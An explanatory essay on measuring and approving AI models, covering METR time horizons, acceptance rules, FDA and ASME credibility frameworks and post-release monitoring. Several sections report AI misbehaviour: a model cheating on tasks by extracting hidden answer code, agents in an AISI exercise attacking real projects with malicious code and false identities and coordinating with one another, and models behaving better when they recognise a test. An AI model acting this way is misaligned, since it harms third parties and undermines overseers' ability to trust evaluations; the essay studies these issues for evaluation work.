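An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete a 100-step task only about 37 percent of the time if any error ruins it. An agent with the same error rate that notices and repairs nine errors out of ten will complete the task about 90 percent of the time. A test of single steps would give the two agents the same score unless it also measured how well they recover. These figures also assume that errors are independent, but in practice a wrong assumption at the start can spoil everything that follows. Testers therefore have to run whole tasks, which cost far more per case than single questions.

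### How METR fits a time horizon

METR summarizes an agent's performance on such tasks with one number, the *50 percent time horizon*. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the time people typically need for tasks that an AI model completes with a 50 percent success rate. It measures how difficult a task the agent can manage rather than how long the agent takes, which is usually less time than people need.

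The current procedure, in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, starts with skilled people. METR pays them to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b · (log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the horizon, and b sets how quickly p falls with each doubling of t. This resembles NIST's regression, with task length as a proxy for difficulty.

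For example, with a horizon of two hours and b = 0.6, an agent succeeds on 65 percent of one-hour tasks and 35 percent of four-hour tasks. It reaches 80 percent success at about 24 minutes and 99 percent at about 36 seconds. METR doesn't report a 99 percent horizon, because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result a lot.

The choice of curve matters most at high reliability. If the agent instead fails at a constant rate per minute of human working time, the same two-hour horizon implies 99 percent success on tasks of 1.7 minutes, almost three times as long as under the assumed curve. Tests on tasks of an hour or more would give little evidence about which curve is right at 99 percent reliability.

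Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for AI models rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Fithian fitted a flexible curve to results from 228 tasks and 26 AI models. It predicted held-out results better than METR's straight line, so the straight line has what the engineers call a model-form error. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which means tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI models. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

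### How few long tasks there are

In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). It also changed or removed tasks with confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or easy ways to cheat. Within weeks, METR (2026) called even the larger set nearly saturated, meaning that the best agents succeeded on too many of its tasks. METR considers any horizon estimate above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks.

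Running each task six times gives less information than running six times as many tasks once each. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed ones, the correlation between runs of the same task was about 0.67, and six runs of one task give about as much information as 1.4 runs on different tasks.

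With the same pattern on 31 long tasks, the margin of error for the success rate would be about 15 percentage points. In the example with b = 0.6, a 15-point change corresponds to doubling or halving the horizon. METR's published intervals are of that size. For example, METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from 2025, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes.

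### One model, three horizons

METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much a result can depend on the scoring rule. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. It calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

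| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The choice of rule changes the estimate by a factor of at least 24. The interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max spans a factor of less than 5, and the interval in the first row spans a factor of 8. The interval in the second row is far wider because leaving out the cheating runs removes all data for several long tasks.

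How to score runs in which the model cheated depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Someone who wants work done as instructed should count cheating as failure. This can underestimate the model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task without it. Excluding those runs also biases the result if cheating is more common on the hardest tasks, because the remaining tasks are then too easy. Counting cheating as success makes sense only for someone whose own tasks have the same loopholes.

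METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, to conclude that the model was not far beyond its competitors. It also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often models cheat, so even the standard rule might give a different figure if the instructions were reworded.

### Benchmark tasks and real work

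METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, but METR says most paid work is messier. OpenAI's internal figures give some idea of the difference. Between March and October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on those of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's formula to the midpoints of those ranges gives a time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October.

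That is much shorter than even the 11.3 hours that METR's standard rule gave GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares data from inside OpenAI and Google with forecasts that extend METR's trend, and concludes that the forecasts greatly overestimate the length of the real research tasks that AI can complete. These comparisons are rough because they depend on how each company defines a task and a success, but the gap is too large to treat a horizon measured on METR's tasks as a forecast for a particular workplace.

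The reliability level also affects how fast the agents seem to improve. Based on the same OpenAI figures, the 50 percent horizon grew by a factor of about 2.6 in seven months, while the 80 percent horizon grew only from about 13 to 16 minutes. The 80 percent horizons are extrapolated to tasks much shorter than those in the data. METR, however, found very similar trends at both levels on its own tasks.

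### Ten runs out of 122

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. In each run, an agent had to solve a challenge inside a simulated network. In ten of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

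Ten of 122 runs is 8.2 percent, with a Wilson interval of about 4.5 to 14 percent. This pooled rate doesn't describe any one model. AISI traced 17 of the 19 actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. That implies the following breakdown.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | 95% interval if runs are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 11–35% |
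| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 0.5–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0–8% |
| All models | 122 | 10 | 4.5–14% |

The runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge and instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. If this dependence produced a design effect of 3, the interval for all models would widen to about 3 to 21 percent. Nobody can estimate the real design effect from one exercise.

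Widening the interval doesn't fully solve the problem, because the later agents worked under different conditions from the first ones. The runs aren't exchangeable, and there may be no single rate to estimate. To get a single rate, AISI would have to restore everything the agents could reach to its original state before each run. That is easy for a simulated network but impossible for the internet.

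The rate also applies only to this test. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, so the setup differed from how the public gets these models. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe the challenge had no permitted solution. Agents also acted this way in some runs with the instructions they needed, so that mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

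### When a model recognises a test

Unlike an aircraft wing, a language model can sometimes behave differently because engineers are testing it. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to identify which came from tests. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for guessing. Models did better on transcripts of agents at work.

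Recognising a test matters if it changes a model's behaviour, and there is some evidence that it does. When Anthropic reduced the internal activity associated with recognising a test in its 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra (quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, November 2026).

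If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the measured failure rate will be too low. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 percent of the situations it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80 percent of tests, the tester will measure a rate of 0.4 percent, a fifth of the rate in use. More tests will only narrow the interval around 0.4 percent. If the model recognises every test, 1,000 clean results will seem to show a rate below 0.3 percent, although the rate in use is still 2 percent.

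Every method that treats test cases as a stand-in for later cases, including conformal prediction, has this weakness. If the model recognises every test, weighting the test cases can't fix the problem, because the data contain no situation that the model takes to be real. If it recognises only some tests, testers can analyse the unrecognised ones separately, but they have to know which those are, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

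The bias can also go the other way, because a model that believes it is in a fictional exercise may do things it would refuse to do in reality. AISI's evidence on what its agents believed is mixed, so its rate could be higher or lower than the rate for agents that know their actions are real.

Testers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real requests, and can compare the results with the model's behaviour after release. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. A better score could then mean either that the model is safer or that it hides its faults better. METR says that telling these apart requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

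### Building a science of evaluation

Weidinger and colleagues look for remedies in the history of other safety tests. In their account, such tests improved safety when they measured risks that occur in real use, when testers revised them as they learned more, and when permanent institutions paid for them. The car industry, for example, first blamed drivers for accidents. Looking at real accidents led it to measure how well a car protects its occupants and later, in Europe, to add the safety of pedestrians and cyclists.

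For AI, this means comparing tests before release with records from afterwards. Weidinger and colleagues imagine a model that writes working code that users often misunderstand and misapply. Developers who learned this from monitoring could add a test of how readable the code is. Similarly, medical trials before approval can't reveal every side effect, so doctors and manufacturers report problems to regulators. Regulators discovered heart inflammation after some COVID-19 vaccinations through such reports.

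Testing general-purpose models is expensive. In 2022, one run of HELM, a broad set of language-model tests, on 30 models required $38,000 in fees for commercial models and 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips for the others. Those tests were mostly fixed questions, and long agent tasks or studies with people cost more. Weidinger and colleagues accept that nobody can assess every use, and suggest starting with the riskiest, such as medicine and law.

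Their proposal improves the evidence but offers no guarantee. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, is working with NIST on a programme that tries to provide one. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* hypothesises that mathematical foundations, together with better measurement and modelling, can guarantee when an AI system will show a capability, when it won't, and why. It argues that a model's answers can change when someone merely rewords a question, so a guarantee has to cover untested cases.

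Patrick Shafto described the programme at a machine-learning conference in 2026, a year after it began. The abstract of Shafto, *Combining theory and benchmarks*, states that there is "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment" today. It describes "promising avenues" towards guaranteed performance, which suggests that the guarantees have not yet been achieved.

That claim is too strong for AI in general, since ECMWF predicts how accurate its learned weather forecasts will be and checks the prediction every day. But the claim is nearly true of a general-purpose model with no stated use. Mathematics alone can't remove the difficulty, because any theorem about future performance depends on an assumption about future cases, as Ben-David's work on covariate shift showed. A successful theory would have to replace "the future resembles the test" with a narrower assumption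 that people can check, such as a list of the ways requests may vary.

### One use at a time

A company that adopts a language model can avoid much of this by validating it for one use, because the model's other abilities, such as writing poetry or software, then don't affect the result. Suppose the company wants to sort customers' emails into 12 departments. It can write down the context of use, fix the version of the model and the instructions, draw 1,000 emails at random from recent months, and have both the model and staff sort them. The binomial interval then applies as it did to X-rays, and conformal prediction can flag doubtful emails for a person to sort.

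Critics can reply that this abandons the question, since people buy general-purpose models because they don't want to specify each use. Validating a hundred uses with 1,000 checked cases each also takes 100,000 human judgements, which the company has to repeat when the developer replaces the model. Employees may also start using the email sorter to draft replies, much as doctors prescribe medicines for unapproved conditions.

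The more serious objection concerns agents. AISI's exercise had a narrow, stated purpose, and some agents went outside it. A validated success rate at the intended task would not have revealed this. For an agent, a statement of use therefore describes what will happen only if something other than the model enforces it, such as a network that blocks all but a few addresses or an account that can't send messages. AISI reached the same conclusion and is adding such controls. Engineers can verify a filter or an account permission against a written specification with ordinary software methods, which they can't do for the model itself. These limits also leave few enough cases to sample. But an agent this confined can do less of the open-ended work that makes agents attractive, so developers and their customers have reasons to loosen the limits.

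## How is the evidence turned into a decision to deploy?

After a company has tested a model for a stated use, somebody has to decide whether the evidence is good enough to release the model. Test results alone aren't enough to decide this, because an error rate of 5 percent may be fine for sorting emails but unacceptable for choosing a drug dose. Engineers who simulate medical devices have a written procedure for deciding how much evidence a model needs, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has adapted it for AI.

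### Matching the evidence to the risk

ASME published the procedure in 2018 as the standard V&V 40. Engineers first write down the question they need to answer and the model's context of use. They then rate the *model influence*, which is how much the decision depends on the model compared with other evidence, and the *decision consequence*, which is how much harm a wrong decision could do. Together, these ratings give the *model risk*. The higher the risk, the more evidence the model needs.

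Suppose a company uses a simulation to predict whether a new stent will break after years of heartbeats. If the company uses the simulation only to choose which designs to test in the laboratory, the laboratory test should catch a weak design that the simulation wrongly predicted would last. If the simulation replaces the laboratory test, the same error could put a weak stent into a patient. A broken stent is equally serious in both cases, but the decision depends much more on the simulation when there is no laboratory test, so the company needs much stronger evidence that the simulation is accurate.

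V&V 40 divides the evidence into 13 factors, such as how thoroughly the engineers checked the program and how closely the test conditions match the intended use. The engineers choose a level of rigour for each factor in advance. The levels for physical test samples, for example, range from a single sample to enough for a statistical conclusion. No formula converts a risk rating into a level, so the engineers have to use their judgement.

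### The FDA's seven steps

FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is a draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. FDA took the ideas of the question, the context of use and the model risk from V&V 40, although ASME wrote that standard for physics-based models. A company should:

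1. define the question that the model will help to answer;
2. define the context of use, including any other evidence that will bear on the question;
3. assess the model risk;
4. plan how to show that the model is credible for this use;
5. carry out the plan;
6. report the results and any departures from the plan;
7. decide whether the model is adequate for this use.

The FDA illustrates the first three steps with two hypothetical drugs. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants, who could go home instead. Drug B comes in vials that hold several doses, and its manufacturer wants to use an AI system to check the fill level of every vial from images.

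| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Who can go home after a dose? | Do the vials contain the right volume? |
| Other evidence | None | Staff measure a sample of vials from each batch |
| Model influence | High | Low |
| Decision consequence | High | High |
| Model risk | High | Medium |

The rating for Drug B depends on which faults the staff can detect by measuring a sample. They will notice if the AI system misjudges a whole batch. But if 1 percent of vials are underfilled and the staff measure 50, they have a 60 percent chance of finding no underfilled vials. For scattered faults like these, the AI system has more influence than the rating suggests.

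In the plan, the company describes the model, its training data and its test data. FDA wants the test data to be independent, for example because they come from a different clinical trial or health system. Every performance estimate should have a confidence interval. If people will work with the model, the company should test how well they perform together.

FDA also wants stricter acceptance criteria for high-risk models, but it gives no numbers. For Drug A, a company might propose that at most 1 percent of the participants sent home may have the reaction. Because staff monitored everyone in the earlier trials, the company can check what happened to the participants the model would have sent home. By the rule of three, it would need about 300 such participants from outside the training data, with no reactions among them. One reaction would raise the number to about 475.

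If the evidence falls short at the last step, the company can test more rigorously, add training data, change the modelling approach, add safeguards, narrow the use, or abandon it. It can also reduce the model's influence by adding other evidence. For Drug A, a doctor could review each participant before discharge. The existing evidence for the model might then be enough, even though the model would be no more accurate.

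The guidance isn't binding and has long been a draft. FDA still marked it "Not for implementation" in March 2026, and IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, called it a draft in October. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported that turnover among senior staff had made it unclear how quickly the agency's AI strategy would proceed. FDA (2026) said in November that a regulatory framework for AI, which federal agencies now call "super intelligence", was a key priority.

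In the meantime, drug companies can work from other texts. Crowell & Moring's *Artificial Intelligence In Life Sciences* (2026), a law firm's note, lists joint principles that FDA and the European Medicines Agency issued in January 2026. The same month, an international body of drug regulators and companies adopted ICH M15, a guideline on models in drug development. The guideline covers machine learning and includes expectations for verification and validation.

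### An acceptance rule fixed in advance

Suppose a system must be at least 95 percent accurate, and it labels 950 of 1,000 randomly drawn cases correctly. The measured accuracy meets the requirement exactly, but the Wilson interval runs from 93.5 to 96.2 percent, so the true accuracy could easily be below 95 percent. A stricter rule requires the lower limit of the interval to reach 95 percent. The system fails under this rule, because it would need to label at least 964 cases correctly.

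The table shows how often systems of different quality would pass a test of 1,000 cases under each rule.

| True accuracy | Passes if the score is at least 95% | Passes if the lower limit is at least 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 10% | Less than 0.1% |
| 95% | 54% | 2% |
| 96% | 95% | 29% |
| 97% | More than 99.9% | 88% |

The stricter rule almost never passes a system that is too inaccurate, but it also rejects most systems with a true accuracy of 96 percent. A developer can give such a system an 80 percent chance of passing by enlarging the test to about 3,500 cases.

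A score of 950 doesn't show that the system breaks the requirement either. The whole interval falls below 95 percent only if the score is 936 or lower. Scores from 937 to 963 are inconclusive, so the outcome depends on the rule. If a mistake would do little harm, a company could reasonably release the system unless the test shows that it is too inaccurate, and 950 would then be good enough. The right rule depends on the consequences of a wrong decision, so statistics can't determine it.

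The developer has to choose the rule, the number of cases and the scoring method before the test. Otherwise, someone who sees a score of 950 can then decide that a lower limit of 93 percent is acceptable. Repeating the test until the system passes also defeats the rule. With 20 tries, a system with a true accuracy of exactly 95 percent has about a one in three chance of passing at least once.

### From the simulator to the live system

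The National Academies' 2025 report on foundation models describes a series of stages for uses where a failure could have very serious consequences, such as controlling a fusion experiment or a power grid. Before the first stage, an organisation sets numerical criteria for accuracy, stability and response time.

| Stage | What the model works with | A fault that this stage can reveal |
|---|---|---|
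| Simulator | A detailed simulation | Unstable control after a disturbance |
| Hardware in the loop | The actual control equipment | Responses that arrive too late |
| Shadow mode | Live data, but no power to act | Real inputs unlike the simulated ones |
| Full use | The live system | Effects of the model's own actions |

The model goes into full use only if it has met the criteria in the simulator and on the hardware. In shadow mode, engineers record what the model would have done while the existing controller stays in charge. The hospitals that hid sepsis scores from clinicians ran a similar test.

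Shadow mode can't show how the live system would respond to the model. Suppose a model always proposes corrections that are slightly too strong. While the existing controller keeps the plant steady, the proposals look almost right. If the model were in control, each correction would overshoot and require another in the opposite direction, and the plant could start to oscillate. This is why the National Academies want tests in which the model controls a simulated plant.

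Any change to the data, the model, the controller or the operating conditions requires a new qualification. This rule is demanding for a company that rents a language model, because the supplier may update it several times a year. The FDA would instead let a company repeat only some of the steps, depending on how much the change affects performance. The company still has to test the new version to measure that effect, but running the old and new versions on the same cases reduces the amount of testing needed.

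The National Academies also plan for failure after release. If the model receives inputs unlike its training data or misses a deadline, a conventional controller takes over. If later evidence shows that the model is unreliable under some conditions, engineers stop using it under those conditions or return it to shadow mode until it qualifies again.

### Maturity scales

A manager approving a model may receive hundreds of pages of evidence. Maturity scales summarise how complete that evidence is. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories introduced one, the *Predictive Capability Maturity Model*, in 2007 for physics simulations. Assessors give a score from 0 to 3 to each of its six elements: geometry, physics, code verification, solution verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification. The manager then compares the scores with the levels that the decision requires.

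Several of those elements don't fit a learned model, which has no equations to solve. Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model*, propose a scale for AI systems with five dimensions: performance, bias and robustness, transparency, safety and security, and usability. Each has four levels, and a system must meet every criterion for a level to reach it. For performance, the levels are:

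1. nobody knows how well the system performs;
2. someone has measured its performance on a similar task;
3. someone has systematically measured it on the intended task, with at least one estimate of uncertainty;
4. someone has measured everything relevant to the task, including how well people do with the system's help, and knows how far to trust the uncertainty estimates.

Steinmetz and colleagues stress that a high score means performance is well known, not that it is good. A system could reach the top level even if careful tests show that it is right only 60 percent of the time, so a manager still needs an acceptance rule. They consider the top level an aspiration for most systems and say that a lower level is often the right target.

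The levels are ranks, so an average of them has no clear meaning. For example, good documentation can raise the average even though it can't make up for unknown accuracy. Assessors may also disagree about which level a system has reached, and a single digit hides the disagreement.

There is also little evidence that a better process, as these scales measure it, leads to better systems. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, report that most existing approaches to evaluating AI lack evidence that they are usable or effective. They built their own approach, which includes a maturity scale, tried it on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing, and asked six experts for their views on it. It identified specific problems in both tools. But they don't claim to have shown that good process causes good outcomes,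 which would take long studies in many fields. For now, the scales are most useful for showing which evidence is missing.

### What standards and laws leave to the developer

Standards bodies and lawmakers mostly say what kinds of evidence a developer should have, not what the results should be. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) is the final draft of technical specification 42119-3, on verifying and validating AI systems. It covers formal proofs, simulation and evaluation, and has an annex on measures of calibration error, but it doesn't prescribe one approach for all systems. The draft went back to the committee after a vote in 2025, and ISO had not published it by April 2026.

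ASME's VVUQ 70 subcommittee covers machine-learning models of mechanical and industrial processes. Its task is to develop procedures for measuring how accurate and credible these models are. As with V&V 20, the user still has to decide how much accuracy is enough.

In a 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asked companies to define the conditions in which a machine-learning system will operate and to show that their data cover those conditions. It also asked for a bound on how much worse the system may perform in operation than in tests. The company chooses the performance measures and proposes the targets.

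Aviation sets one strict limit for aircraft systems as a whole, which is that catastrophic failures must occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Testing can't demonstrate such a low rate, so designers can limit what a learned component controls, for example by adding a conventional monitor that can override it.

The EU's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy (Article 15). Developers must state in the instructions the level of accuracy and the metrics they used. The article sets no minimum and doesn't require a confidence interval, so a developer could report 95 percent accuracy after testing 20 cases or 20,000. The requirement will apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

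Leaving out the numbers makes sense because the accuracy a model needs depends on its use, but it also lets developers choose thresholds they know they will meet. Outsiders can check for this only if the developer publishes the threshold, the reason for it, the number of cases and the interval.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Reuters report citing the *Wall Street Journal*. The reported reason includes no failure rate, threshold or uncertainty. To assess the decision, an outsider would need to know how many test runs OpenAI made, in how many of them the model exceeded its authority, how serious those cases were, and what failure rate OpenAI had decided beforehand to accept.

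A developer needs much less evidence to stop a release than to approve one. Suppose the limit is one violation in 1,000 runs. If a model commits three violations in 100 runs, the interval for its true rate is about 1 to 8 percent, and even the lower end is about ten times the limit. Those 100 runs are enough to reject the model, provided they resemble real use. To show that a model meets the limit, the developer would need about 3,000 runs without a violation.

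Without published figures, OpenAI's decision is therefore easier to defend than releasing a successor would be. Even 3,000 clean runs would be weaker evidence if the successor could recognise tests, as GPT-6.2 Astra showed signs of doing.

### Why approval depends on monitoring

Tests before release are based on past cases, so an approval holds only as long as the conditions behind it do. Cunha, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering*, argue that engineers need more than predictive performance to deploy a model, including monitoring throughout its life. For drug manufacturing, the FDA wants companies to plan which performance measures they will monitor, how often, and what result will trigger a new test.

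Such a plan needs its own acceptance rule. Suppose a hospital approves a system that is 97 percent accurate, and experts check 200 random cases each month. At that accuracy, they should find about six errors a month. If the hospital investigates whenever they find 13 or more, it will get a false alarm about once in ten years. If accuracy falls to 94 percent, each month's sample has a 42 percent chance of triggering an investigation, so the hospital will notice after about two and a half months on average. With 10,000 cases a month, the system will have made about 700 extra errors by then. A larger sample would reveal the drop sooner but take more of the experts' time.

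In August 2026, the FDA issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, such as language models (FDA, 2026). The agency is considering accepting more uncertainty before release in exchange for more monitoring afterwards, according to *FDA In Flux* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz. Manufacturers would periodically repeat benchmark tests, and clinicians would review samples of the device's output.

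Before release, FDA might assess these devices somewhat as examiners assess doctors, because exhaustive testing isn't practical when a device accepts almost any input. A manufacturer would first test its device's clinical knowledge, safety and communication on benchmarks, then confirm the results under realistic clinical conditions. But an exam result is weaker evidence of untested abilities for a language model than for a doctor. An examiner can assume that a doctor who answers hard questions about drug doses can also do simple arithmetic and remember what a patient said a minute ago, whereas a language model can fail at easy tasks after succeeding at hard ones.

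Monitoring works best when errors are frequent enough to appear in a sample, people can recognise them, and the harm is reversible. A device that summarises medical records may meet these conditions if clinicians compare its summaries with the originals. Monitoring is a poor substitute for evidence gathered before deployment if a failure is rare and catastrophic, because the first sign of a problem may be the accident.
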